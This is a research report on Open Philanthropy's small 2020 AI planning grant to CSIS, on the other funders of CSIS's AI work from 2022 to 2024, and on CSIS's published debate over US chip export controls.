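# Open Philanthropy's funding of AI policy research at CSIS

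## The two organisations and the planning grant of 2020

Open Philanthropy has been one of the largest private funders of AI policy work in Washington. Its published grants include a $118,307 AI planning grant, made in September 2020, to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, to work out possible projects. No published AI grant to CSIS has been found for 2022 to 2024, when CSIS published its widely read studies of US limits on chip exports.

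### Who recommends, who pays, and what becomes public

Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, researches where money should go and advises wealthy donors. Most of the money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who have a foundation called Good Ventures. According to the announcement of the new name, the couple has given more than $4 billion with the organisation's help (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

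The foundation and its adviser are formally separate but very close in practice. According to Good Ventures' *How do we decide what to fund?*, the foundation has no full-time staff and relies on Open Philanthropy and on GiveWell, a charity evaluator. In 2023 it paid $575 million towards grants that Open Philanthropy recommended and about $4 million towards other interests of its own. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, Tuna chairs the board that governs the company employing Open Philanthropy's grantmakers, and Moskovitz sits on it.

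A grant usually begins with one staff member, the grant investigator, who finds a possible recipient and has a first conversation. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the investigator then writes a short note for senior colleagues and, if they are interested, spends one to three months on the case. A fuller write-up goes to senior staff for conditional approval. If they give it, a formal recommendation goes to the body that will pay, which may be Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund (an account at a public charity from which a donor proposes gifts). The paying body does the legal checks and makes the final decision, but more than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have been funded. Open Philanthropy described the same division of labour before its name changed. So when a grant record contains the words "Open Philanthropy recommended", Open Philanthropy almost certainly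 made the decision in practice.

Most grants then appear in a public grants database, with the recipient, amount, date and purpose, and Good Ventures keeps its own database. In *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, Coefficient Giving promises to publish the "vast majority" of grants, with rare exceptions. In an earlier statement, *Our process for publishing grant pages*, Open Philanthropy promised to publish "almost all", omitting some because grantees ask for privacy or work on contentious political questions, where publicity could help their opponents prepare. A missing entry is therefore decent evidence, but not proof, that there was no grant.

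Recipients' own publications are a second place to look, but Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* says that grantees may choose whether to name it as a funder of a paper. CSIS's own rule is stricter.

### CSIS and its money

CSIS, founded in 1962, is a nonprofit that works mainly on foreign policy and national security and calls itself bipartisan. CSIS's *Financial Information* says that its money comes from individuals, private foundations, corporations and government agencies, and promises to disclose any support for a specific project on the relevant publication or event page. CSIS also publishes a yearly list of donors. The list for the fiscal year ending in September 2025 covers gifts of $5,000 or more. CSIS's *Our Donors* explains that the list combines restricted project money with unrestricted support and endowment gifts, so a donor's presence on it doesn't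 show what the gift was for.

The profile *Center for Strategic and International Studies* on Impala, a site that gathers nonprofits' accounts, lists revenue of $59.8 million for 2024, 72% of it from contributions and 10% from government grants, and expenses of $65.1 million. The 2020 grant of $118,307 equals about 0.2% of CSIS's 2024 revenue.

The Wadhwani Foundation shares its name with the Wadhwani AI Center, CSIS's programme on AI policy. CSIS's *Foundation and Nonprofit*, an undated list of donors by size of gift, places the foundation in the top band, $250,000 and up. It lists Open Philanthropy in the lowest band, $5,000 to $49,999, without stating a purpose.

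### Why Open Philanthropy funds AI governance

Luke Muehlhauser, the grant investigator for the CSIS award, explained the reasoning behind it within months, while Joe Biden was still president-elect. His essay for Open Philanthropy, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, opens with a precedent from 1991, when the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Ash Carter and his co-authors on the resulting report briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who later that year introduced the law that paid for dismantling thousands of warheads. Muehlhauser chose the case as an example of technology policy having a very large effect, and said he did not think AI resembled loose nuclear weapons.

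The aim was good outcomes from "transformative AI", which he defined as software that changes the world's course at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Open Philanthropy cared most about reducing the risk of catastrophe from such systems, but it would also fund work on nearer and more tractable questions if it thought the work improved the odds of a good outcome. Grantees did not have to share its interest in transformative AI, so a security think tank such as CSIS could accept the money without adopting the funder's view of the future.

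The difficulty was knowing what to push for. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might lower the risk, or it might hand the lead to countries with weaker safety standards. Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm, on top of the usual doubt about whether anyone can reach it. He illustrated its effect with a calculation. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. The expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at a cost of $25,000 a unit. Now suppose the grant has the same 40% chance of success, but a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm and a 40% chance of producing nothing. The expected benefit drops to 40 − 20 = 20 units and the cost doubles to $50,000 a unit, even though success is still twice as likely as harm.

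Muehlhauser had no fixed list of policy goals at the time, because his expectations about their effects were still shifting. He put research into which goals are worth having first among the kinds of work he supported. He also backed advocacy for the few goals that already looked sound, such as better methods for gaining high confidence in advanced AI systems. He supported scholarships and career advice to bring able people into the field, as well as training and advice for governments, especially on matters such as technology competition between great powers.

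In a footnote, he listed 37 grants since 2015 with at least some AI governance motive, 17 of them from 2020. He put CSIS in the group for which he roughly guessed that more than 90% of the money supported AI governance.

### Where chips come in

Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods and technology abroad or require a licence for it. In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Some rules require a licence for any item on a list. Others depend on the buyer or the purpose, so an ordinary part needs a licence if it is going to a missile programme. BIS argued in its *BIS guiding principles* for combining both methods, because it thought a system based mainly on lists no longer suited current conditions. In October 2022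 it imposed controls on advanced AI chips bound for China.

A funder worried about AI risk has a fairly direct reason to care about this, because whoever can see and restrict the sale of advanced chips has some say over who builds powerful AI. Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of these specialised processors. Because they are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones, they are easier to control than algorithms, which anyone can copy at almost no cost.

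Even so, export controls are not an obvious cause for such a funder. Writing in a personal capacity, Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, proposed tracking cutting-edge chips, licensing the large clusters that train frontier models, and building security features into chips, partly to check compliance with export controls. But he left export controls on hardware off his list, and in a footnote he saw "both pros and cons" in them. He said that controls on chipmaking equipment help keep the supply chain unified, so that later safety measures can be applied to it, but he did not say what the cons were. These opinions were tentative and came two and a half years after the CSIS grant, so they are poor evidence of what anyone intended in 2020.

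### The grant of September 2020

Open Philanthropy recommended $118,307 to CSIS to explore possible projects on AI accident risk "in the context of technology competition", under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. The matching entry in Good Ventures' database, *Center for Strategic and International Studies*, gives the date as September 2020. CSIS staff reviewed the very short public description of the grant before it went online. The amount changed in May 2021, but the earlier figure is not public, so it is unclear whether the grant grew or shrank.

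"Accident risk" usually means harm from AI systems that behave in ways nobody intended, as opposed to deliberate misuse. Competition increases this risk if a government or company that fears falling behind deploys a system before testing it properly. The description doesn't explain any of this. It also doesn't mention chips or export controls, or name any person or programme at CSIS, so it provides no basis for linking the money to the Wadhwani AI Center or to the later work on chips.

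No known publication credits the grant. This is weak evidence of anything, since a planning grant would naturally produce a proposal or a set of conversations. Coefficient Giving currently asks for no formal written report by default, and the investigator usually checks in by phone or with a form. If the same was true in 2020, there may never have been a document for outsiders to find.

Helen Toner, in *Our Grantmaking So Far*, an account of Open Philanthropy's early methods, counted it modestly in a grant's favour if it let the funder test a working relationship with an organisation it might support more heavily later. Whether that was a motive for the CSIS grant is unknown, but the grant was small enough to fit. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University* records that it launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a new think tank at Georgetown, with $55 million over five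 years. The center was the flagship of Open Philanthropy's Washington funding, and the CSIS grant equalled about four days of its budget from that award.

### What the other small grants led to

CSIS was one of several institutions working on the same question for Open Philanthropy. Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) received $67,000, and Open Philanthropy described the purpose in the same words. A third recipient was Rice, Hadley, Gates and Manuel, a consulting firm whose partners include former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Longterm Wiki's *Rice, Hadley, Gates and Manuel LLC*, which reproduces the database entry, shows a $25,000 contract from September 2020 on AI accident risk and technology competition. Muehlhauser investigated all three awards, which total $210,307. CSIS received a little over half. According to the firm's entry, Open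 Philanthropy does not usually publish contracts, so payments made by contract can also be missing from the public record.

In July 2021 Stanford's centre received a further $365,361 to study hypothetical scenarios about AI and strategic stability. Good Ventures' *Center for International Security and Cooperation* presents this as following the support of September 2020. The new subject was slightly different, though the earlier one could plausibly lead to it.

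The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, received much more than CSIS. Open Philanthropy recommended a planning grant of $24,350 to explore AI governance projects. In October 2020 CNAS received $116,744 for work by Paul Scharre on AI and security, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security*. This was nearly the size of the CSIS grant, but it paid for projects by a named researcher. In September 2021 CNAS received another $101,187 for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on the risks of military AI, as Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security* shows. Good Ventures also lists $5,149,398 over three years from July 2022 for AI policy and governance, and a later renewal added $8,324,325 over three more years.

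CNAS is an imperfect comparison because Open Philanthropy already knew the organisation when it funded the planning. Muehlhauser's list includes grants to CNAS from 2017 and 2018 for work by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy. Stanford's centre is a closer match to CSIS because its first grant had the same purpose, month and investigator. It received a second grant ten months later. No published follow-up grant to CSIS has been found, and there is no explanation in the public record.

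## Who paid for AI research at CSIS from 2022 to 2024

The largest documented gift for AI work at CSIS in these years was a $5 million commitment from Romesh Wadhwani, a software entrepreneur and CSIS trustee, for a new AI centre. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant process financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended another $291,000. The only known payment linked to Open Philanthropy is $45,000 from Good Ventures to support a technology policy fellow. It appears in a tax return, but searches for CSIS in the grants database don't find it.

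### The grants database

Searches of the database find only one CSIS entry in any programme, the 2020 planning grant. That entry is very unlikely to include money from 2022 or later, because the only change noted on its page dates from May 2021. Open Philanthropy does sometimes enlarge a grant by changing the figure on its existing page. In July 2022, for example, it recommended a grant of $4,816,710 over three years to CNAS, and in April 2024 it raised the figure to $5,149,398.

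Contracts are a bigger gap in the database because Open Philanthropy does not publish most of them. One that it did publish, with the research organisation Rethink Priorities, paid $612,185 for projects on AI governance. Some unpublished contracts could also be large, and a database search would probably miss a similar contract with CSIS.

### Good Ventures' tax return

A US private foundation must list the grants it pays on its yearly tax return, Form 990-PF, whether or not it publicises them, so the return is a useful check on the database. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for July 2022 to June 2023 lists about $321 million in grants. One line names CSIS, with $45,000 for "tech policy fellow support at CSIS", or about 0.014% of the total.

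The return also has a second schedule, which lists grants that the foundation had approved but not yet paid. These came to $134.7 million, and none were for CSIS. The schedule does include the unpaid part of the CNAS grant. Good Ventures Foundation paid CNAS $1,533,869 during the year and still owed it $3,282,841, which together equal the $4,816,710 that Open Philanthropy first published. If Good Ventures had been partway through a multi-year grant to CSIS in June 2023, the remaining instalments should have appeared in this schedule too.

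The tax return would not list a grant that Good Ventures had already paid in full, which may have happened with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank. Open Philanthropy recommended $597,717 over two years to Carnegie for research on international AI governance led by Matt Sheehan. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, the entry for a later grant, dates the earlier support to March 2022. The tax return lists only $25,907 for Carnegie, all for fellowships, and no future payments. Either Good Ventures paid the research grant in full before July 2022 or another body paid it. A CSIS grant from the first half of 2022 could be absent for the same reason.

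The return also can't rule out a grant approved after June 2023. Both possibilities could be checked in the returns for the years before and after. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a page in the news organisation's collection of nonprofit tax filings, shows that the foundation filed those two returns and reported charitable disbursements of $343.6 million in the year to June 2022 and $377.4 million in the year to June 2024. Those totals don't show who received the money.

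Funding could also have come from an organisation other than Good Ventures. Good Ventures' return lists the Open Philanthropy Action Fund as a separate organisation under common control. The fund is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby more freely than a charity, and its grants would not appear on Good Ventures' return. Donor-advised funds are another possible route, but Good Ventures reported on its return that it had not given to one over which it or its insiders had advisory privileges.

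The totals suggest that a good deal of money may travel by other routes. Good Ventures reports paying $575 million in 2023 towards grants recommended by Open Philanthropy. According to ProPublica, the foundation's charitable disbursements in the two tax years that overlap 2023 came to about $715 million. For the foundation to have paid the $575 million alone, it would have had to make about 80% of those disbursements in calendar year 2023. That is possible, but it seems more likely that other bodies paid part of the $575 million.

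Foundations must name their five highest-paid contractors on the return. Good Ventures Foundation's list has Rethink Priorities third, at $690,000 for project consulting, and a law firm fifth, at $427,965. CSIS isn't listed, so any contract it had with the foundation that year can't have been worth more than $427,965. Open Philanthropy could still have hired CSIS directly.

### The $45,000 fellowship payment

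The same return lists similar Good Ventures payments of $92,000 to the Brookings Institution for AI experts' fellowships, $27,472 to the Center for Democracy and Technology for a fellowship related to AI risks, and $9,750 to the Nuclear Threat Initiative for "tech policy fellowship support". Carnegie's $25,907 was also for fellowships.

These payments fit a fellowship programme that Open Philanthropy ran. Its list of technology policy fellows for 2022 includes two at Brookings, two at Carnegie, one at the Center for Democracy and Technology, and others in government offices. The tax return also shows stipends of about $40,000 to $118,000 each paid directly to at least eleven technology policy fellows, including those at Brookings and Carnegie. Good Ventures probably paid the fellows and also contributed to their host institutions' costs, and CSIS probably hosted a fellow on similar terms.

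Open Philanthropy almost certainly recommended the payment, given how Good Ventures works. The fellow's subject is much less clear, because the return lists neither a name nor a subject for the CSIS payment. Open Philanthropy placed the fellowship under two of its focus areas, AI risk and biosecurity, so the fellow may not have worked on AI. It is therefore generous to count the $45,000 as support for AI research at CSIS, and any link to chip research would be a guess.

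CSIS could also have received help from Open Philanthropy indirectly, through fellowships. Good Ventures Foundation paid $11,837,990 in general support to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks. If Horizon pays for a fellow's time at a think tank, the think tank gains a researcher without receiving a grant from Good Ventures. But a payment to Horizon is not evidence that CSIS benefited, and each placement would need to be documented separately.

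### CSIS's donor list

CSIS lists Open Philanthropy in its lowest band of foundation donors, SFF in the $100,000 to $249,999 band, and the Wadhwani Foundation in the highest.

The list has no date. The introduction to CSIS's donor pages refers to fiscal year 2025, but the list may be older. Its use of the name Open Philanthropy does little to date it, since that fits any year before the name changed. The list can't confidently be assigned to 2022–2024, and no earlier lists were found for comparison.

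If the list covers the year to September 2023 and the $45,000 fellowship payment arrived after September 2022, the payment would fit Open Philanthropy's band. Good Ventures isn't listed by name, so CSIS may credit Open Philanthropy for money that Good Ventures pays. None of this establishes that Open Philanthropy's entry refers to the fellowship payment.

The list is more useful as an upper limit, because it shows that CSIS recorded less than $50,000 from Open Philanthropy in whichever year it covers. The CNAS grant averages about $1.7 million a year and the 2022 Carnegie grant about $299,000, and a grant of either size to CSIS would have put Open Philanthropy in the top band. The limit applies only to one year and to gifts that CSIS credited to Open Philanthropy by name. Money given through an intermediary may appear under the intermediary's name.

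### The Wadhwani gift

On 3 April 2023 CSIS (2023) announced the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, now called the Wadhwani AI Center, and said that a $5 million commitment from Romesh Wadhwani had made it possible. CSIS's *Launch Event* (2023), a page for an event held the same day, credits the Wadhwani Foundation, which he established in 2000. Both sources almost certainly describe the same gift. The page also names Gregory C. Allen as the centre's director.

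The gift supports a whole centre, whose stated purpose is to produce research and recommendations for policymakers on AI and other advanced technologies. It is the best-documented source of money for CSIS's AI work after April 2023, but it can't be assumed to have paid for work published before then. It isn't clear how quickly CSIS received the money. If it arrived evenly over five years, for example, it would come to $1 million a year, or about 1.7% of CSIS's 2024 revenue.

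Wadhwani, the centre's main known donor, was also a trustee of CSIS, which housed it. CSIS said he had founded and led software and AI companies for decades. That background gives him an obvious interest in AI policy, but it doesn't show what he thinks about selling chips to China.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $291,000 for CSIS as general support for its "AI Governance Project". The funders in that round were Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. They share many of Open Philanthropy's worries about advanced AI, but SFF is a separate funder.

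SFF arrived at such figures through a procedure it calls the S-process. Six advisers, called recommenders, each estimated how much good an extra dollar to each applicant would do at different levels of funding. A program then simulated the recommenders taking turns to allocate money where their own estimates valued it most. The recommenders discussed the results and revised their estimates. The funders chose how far to defer to each recommender and could adjust the final amounts. The system favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes, so the CSIS figure doesn't mean that all six thought highly of the project.

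The $155,000 in brackets next to the $291,000 is a "speculation grant", which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) awards to some applicants before the round is finished. Under SFF's rules, the intended total is the larger of the two figures, so CSIS was due $291,000 in all, made up of the $155,000 speculation grant and a further $136,000. Adding the two figures to get $446,000 would count the speculation grant twice.

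The $291,000 is only a recommendation, and SFF warned that some grants might fall through for practical reasons. CSIS's donor list is decent evidence that SFF paid CSIS something, but CSIS listed SFF one band below the top band, where a gift of $291,000 within one fiscal year would belong. Either part of the grant, $155,000 or $136,000, would fit the lower band, so the entry may reflect one instalment, but it may also reflect a different gift from another year.

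The announcement also gives no details of the project. CSIS has more than one programme that deals with AI, and "AI Governance Project" is not the name of the Wadhwani centre, which CSIS launched in the same half-year. No particular report on chips can be attributed to the grant unless the grant is listed in the report's acknowledgements.

### Companies with a stake in chip sales

Export controls reduce chip makers' sales, so gifts from those companies would matter to anyone judging the independence of CSIS's work. CSIS keeps separate lists for foundations, for companies and trade associations, and for the US and allied governments, so the absence of chip makers from the foundation list doesn't show whether they gave money.

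The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body, appears on the foundation list in the $50,000 to $99,999 band. CSIS does not say what the gift was for, and even a large gift from a chip maker would not show that the company had paid for AI research.

### How the sums compare

| Recipient | Source of money or recommendation | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
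| CSIS | Romesh Wadhwani and his foundation | $5,000,000 | April 2023 | New AI centre |
| CSIS | SFF | $291,000 | First half of 2023 | AI Governance Project |
| CSIS | Good Ventures | $45,000 | July 2022 to June 2023 | Technology policy fellow |
| CNAS | Open Philanthropy | $5,149,398 over three years | July 2022 | AI policy and governance |
| Carnegie | Open Philanthropy | $597,717 over two years | March 2022 | International AI governance |
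| Carnegie | Open Philanthropy | $443,732 over two years | April 2025 | International AI governance |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Open Philanthropy | $240,597 | 2025 | Enforcement of chip export controls |

Wadhwani's commitment was about 17 times SFF's recommendation and 111 times the fellowship payment. CSIS and CNAS each had roughly $5 million for AI policy from one main backer, Wadhwani for CSIS and Open Philanthropy for CNAS. The Wadhwani commitment equals about 8.4% of CSIS's 2024 revenue, the SFF recommendation 0.5% and the fellowship payment less than 0.1%.

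Good Ventures Foundation made its largest payments to other policy research institutions. In the year CSIS received $45,000, the foundation paid Georgetown University $17,890,000 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the RAND Corporation $26,666,667 in general support. It had approved a further $23.8 million for RAND.

Some of that year's smaller grants directly concerned chips or computing power. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a think tank in Berlin, received $100,961 for research on the semiconductor industry and the movement of skilled workers. The Centre for Effective Altruism received $50,532 for a workshop on "compute governance", which means using control over computing power to influence how AI develops. The subject of both grants is clear from Open Philanthropy's one-line descriptions, as is the subject of its 2025 grant to the Institute for Security and Technology.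 A grant to CSIS for research on chip controls would probably have been as easy to recognise from its description.

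## What CSIS published on chip export controls

CSIS authors published at least ten studies and commentaries on chip export controls between October 2022 and spring 2025, and none of the ten lists Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures as a funder. The authors disagreed about the controls. Gregory C. Allen, who became director of the Wadhwani AI Center, supported them but criticised how the government carried them out. Colleagues in CSIS's trade and innovation programmes warned that the controls were speeding up the development of China's chip industry and costing American firms revenue. CSIS takes no policy positions, so the views in each report belong to its authors.

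### The rules of October 2022

In early September 2022 news broke that the US government had told Nvidia and AMD, two American designers of AI chips, to stop selling their most powerful models to China without a licence. Critics thought this would backfire because Chinese designers, who had struggled to compete with Nvidia partly because they had too few customers, would now gain Nvidia's customers in China. In *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* (2022), Allen called this reasoning sound but said the critics had seen only part of the plan, the rest of which BIS released on 7 October.

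Allen described four sets of limits, each closing a way around the one before:

1. **Chips.** Nobody in China could buy AI chips above a certain performance without a US licence, which BIS would normally refuse.
2. **Design software.** Chinese companies might then design their own chips, but the leading design programs came from three companies based mainly in the US. The rules also barred factories anywhere in the world from making high-end AI chips for Chinese designers if they used American software or machines.
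3. **Chipmaking machines.** China might then make the chips at home, so the rules restricted the machines needed for advanced production. For processors, the limit fell at roughly the 16-nanometre generation, where a lower number means a more advanced process. China's leading manufacturer, SMIC, had only just reached mass production at 14 nanometres, eight years after Intel.
4. **Components.** China might then build its own machines, so the rules also restricted the American parts that would go into them.

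The limits on chips and design software applied to foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

The controls covered all of China because narrower ones had failed. In 2015 the US stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres. Allen wrote that the centres kept getting the processors through shell companies and used them to build new supercomputers.

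The four-part scheme is Allen's interpretation. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS justified the controls mainly by China's use of advanced computing for weapons design, military decisions and surveillance. Allen went further and described a policy of "strangling with an intent to kill" aimed at large parts of China's technology industry. In *Seismic Shift*, other CSIS authors adopted his account of the four aims.

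Allen approved of the policy but listed several gaps. Chinese companies could still buy chips for data centres abroad and smuggle some home. Allies that made important equipment had not yet joined. BIS also lacked the money to do its job, which had become much harder.

### How the A800 escaped the rules

Under the 2022 limit, a chip needed a licence only if it met both of two conditions. Allen gave them as at least 300 trillion operations per second and an interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, of at least 600 gigabytes per second. ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide to the rules, gives the same interconnect figure. The second condition spared chips for devices such as games consoles, which can be powerful but, unlike chips for training large AI models, don't need fast links to thousands of other chips.

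BIS measured processing power by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers being processed, and set the threshold at 4,800. For the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, that equals Allen's figure of 300 trillion operations per second (300 × 16 = 4,800).

According to Nvidia's specifications, its A100 chip could perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and had an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Its processing score was therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it met both conditions. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but an interconnect speed of only 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 met only the first condition, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence.

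In *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), Allen explained how Nvidia managed this so quickly. US officials had assumed that designing a new chip for China would take years, leaving Chinese customers with a much weaker model from 2017. But Nvidia builds electrical fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts after manufacture. It blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their links, turning them into A800s. The H800, a slowed version of the newer H100, needed a minor redesign.

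Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022. The government did not act until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China in the intervening year, though that figure includes chips that few customers used for AI.

The October 2023 revision dropped the interconnect condition. A chip now needed a licence if its "total processing performance", the new name for the processing score, was 4,800 or more. The A800 scored 4,992, so it now needed a licence despite its slower links.

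A second test covered chips that scored at least 1,600 and had a high "performance density", meaning a lot of processing power for their area. BIS added it to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match a restricted one. Officials said the density test would catch the A800 and H800, according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily. However, the A800's processing score alone was enough to restrict it.

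### Allen on enforcement, memory chips and Huawei

Allen wrote about BIS's resources again in October 2024 in *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*. The bureau had fewer than 600 employees and just under $200 million a year to police trillions of dollars in trade, and chips were one of hundreds of technologies it covered. Journalists at The Information had found at least eight networks smuggling AI chips into China, each with reported deals worth more than $100 million, over half of BIS's annual budget. Allen wanted Congress to fund more enforcement agents and better data analysis, and the intelligence agencies to help as they had during the Cold War.

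Allen's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes the next major change. On 2 December 2024, BIS extended the restrictions to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it busy. One analyst estimated that this memory accounts for about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market. The new limit applied to memory that moved more than 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of area. BIS also added 140 organisations to its Entity List of restricted buyers and claimed authority over foreign chipmaking machines that contained even one chip made with American equipment. Machines exported from Japan and the Netherlands were exempt from this last rule if those countries had equivalent controls.

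Allen thought the package came too late. News of the memory restrictions had leaked by the end of July, and Chinese companies were stockpiling by early August. BIS also left CXMT, China's strongest maker of working memory, off the Entity List, although the company had reportedly almost tripled its production capacity in two years. The US updated its rules about once a year, while Chinese buyers could respond within weeks.

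Even so, Allen rejected the claim that the controls had failed. SMIC had once expected to produce hundreds of thousands of wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) a month at the 7-nanometre generation, but was stuck in the low tens of thousands. He also quoted Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who had said his problem was the chip bans, not money.

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when it released a model that rivalled leading American ones. The company had trained an earlier model, V3, on H800s for 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at $2 per chip-hour. Many commentators took the low cost as proof that export controls didn't work. Allen replied in his March 2025 report that the figure covered only the final training run, not the earlier experiments. He attributed much of DeepSeek's success to the flaw in the 2022 rules, which left the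 H800 legal to sell to China until October 2023.

Allen considered Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, a bigger threat than DeepSeek. Government officials told CSIS that Huawei had used shell companies to get more than 2 million chip dies (cut pieces of silicon) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Huawei's Ascend 910C needs two dies, so this was enough for a million chips, but industry sources said only about 75% made it through final assembly, which would leave roughly 750,000. Each had about 60% of the performance of an Nvidia H100 for running AI models, but Huawei's chips were much less attractive for training them.

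SMIC was also making dies for Huawei. About 80 fit on a wafer, and Allen's sources said only 20%, or 16, worked fully. SMIC hoped to process 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. If it used them all for Huawei's AI chips, it would get 800,000 good dies a month, enough for 400,000 chips before assembly losses. Allen thought SMIC was unlikely to do so, because it also made phone chips and had other customers.

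These estimates depend heavily on unnamed sources. The Financial Times had reported that 40% of the dies worked, which would double the output. Allen's sources disputed that figure, and he suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted partly defective chips. Allen concluded that even very aggressive controls were unlikely to give the US a lead of more than a year or two.

### The case that controls help China

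In *Balancing the Ledger*, written after the October 2023 revision, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell found that the controls had hurt some Chinese companies but that the overall results were mixed. The memory maker YMTC was laying off 10% of its staff, and SMIC had warned of delays at a new plant. But China had launched another chip investment fund worth about $41 billion, and Huawei had released a phone with an unexpectedly advanced Chinese-made processor. The authors feared that American companies would lose Chinese customers, then have less to spend on research, and eventually lose their technological lead, while state-backed Chinese rivals could keep operating without profits.

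*Collateral Damage*, a 2024 paper by Kirti Gupta, Chris Borges and Andrea Leonard Palazzi, gives figures for what the controls cost American companies. It relies mainly on a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, which found that the market value of affected American companies fell 2.5%, or $130 billion in total, after the October 2022 announcement. The companies' revenue, profitability and employment also fell. They cut ties with Chinese customers and did not find replacements elsewhere, while the Chinese companies turned to local suppliers.

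China bought 31.4% of the world's semiconductors in 2022, and American firms supplied 53.4% of that market. Their sales to China therefore made up about 17% of world purchases, although the controls affected only some of those sales. The authors wrote that, in the worst case, falling sales and falling research spending could feed each other in a "death spiral". There was little sign of this yet, as affected companies had kept up their capital spending and an index of American chip shares had recovered. The $130 billion was a fall in share values, not lost sales.

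*The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch) divided China's response into two strategies. "Design-out" means replacing American products with similar ones from China or a third country. "Design-around" means developing a different technology that makes the restricted product unnecessary. For example, better ways of packaging chips together might let China match the performance of advanced chips without the machines needed to make them. If either strategy worked, the US would lose sales, leverage, and what it learns about China's industry by selling to it.

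The first report in the series appeared in October 2024. In the second, published that November, Reinsch and colleagues applied the argument to chipmaking machines. They wanted the US government to limit new controls it imposed alone and to offer allies incentives to join shared ones, so that Japanese and European suppliers would not take the business American companies lost.

Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell were more pessimistic by spring 2025. In *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, they called the controls at best a "short-term palliative". They still thought it made sense to deny China the most advanced technology, but chips are small and easy to smuggle, and Chinese companies could often get by with slightly worse products. One recent Huawei phone had 33 Chinese components and only five foreign ones. The three wanted much more public spending on American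 chip research.

### Allen's reply

Allen answered the substitution argument in late 2024 with *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. China had been trying to replace foreign chip technology since well before the US tightened its controls in 2018. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, and a 2015 roadmap set detailed targets, including Chinese production before 2030 of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. China had also come to dominate solar panels without any American export controls to prompt it.

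His data on toolmakers complicated the claim about lost revenue. The three largest American toolmakers' sales to China grew faster than their sales elsewhere every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). Chinese toolmakers' research spending grew very quickly both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. In 2023 they supplied only 9.6% of the equipment bought in China, or 15% by another estimate.

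Allen acknowledged that some of his evidence supports his opponents. The US restrictions on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 alarmed China's leaders. In 2019, before any significant controls applied to it, YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain because it feared future controls, and it assigned more than 800 people to the work. Allen accepted that controls had made China want its own equipment more, but argued that they also made the equipment harder to build by cutting off parts and expert help. He also thought Chinese buyers were stockpiling machines ahead of future restrictions. If so, the toolmakers' strong sales may have included purchases that would otherwise have been made in later years, and they are weak evidence about long-term losses.

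The dispute is therefore mainly about speed. *Double-Edged Sword* agreed that China had wanted self-reliance for decades, but said the 2022 rules had turned a government ambition into an urgent project for the whole industry. Allen's history shows that the ambition predated the controls, but not how quickly China would have pursued it without them, and no CSIS author could observe that.

Revenue losses also depend on the product. Allen pointed out in his DeepSeek report that Nvidia had more customers than chips, so chips it couldn't sell to China went to other buyers, mostly American. That argument works for AI chips during a shortage, but not for the other companies in the New York Fed study, which had not found new customers.

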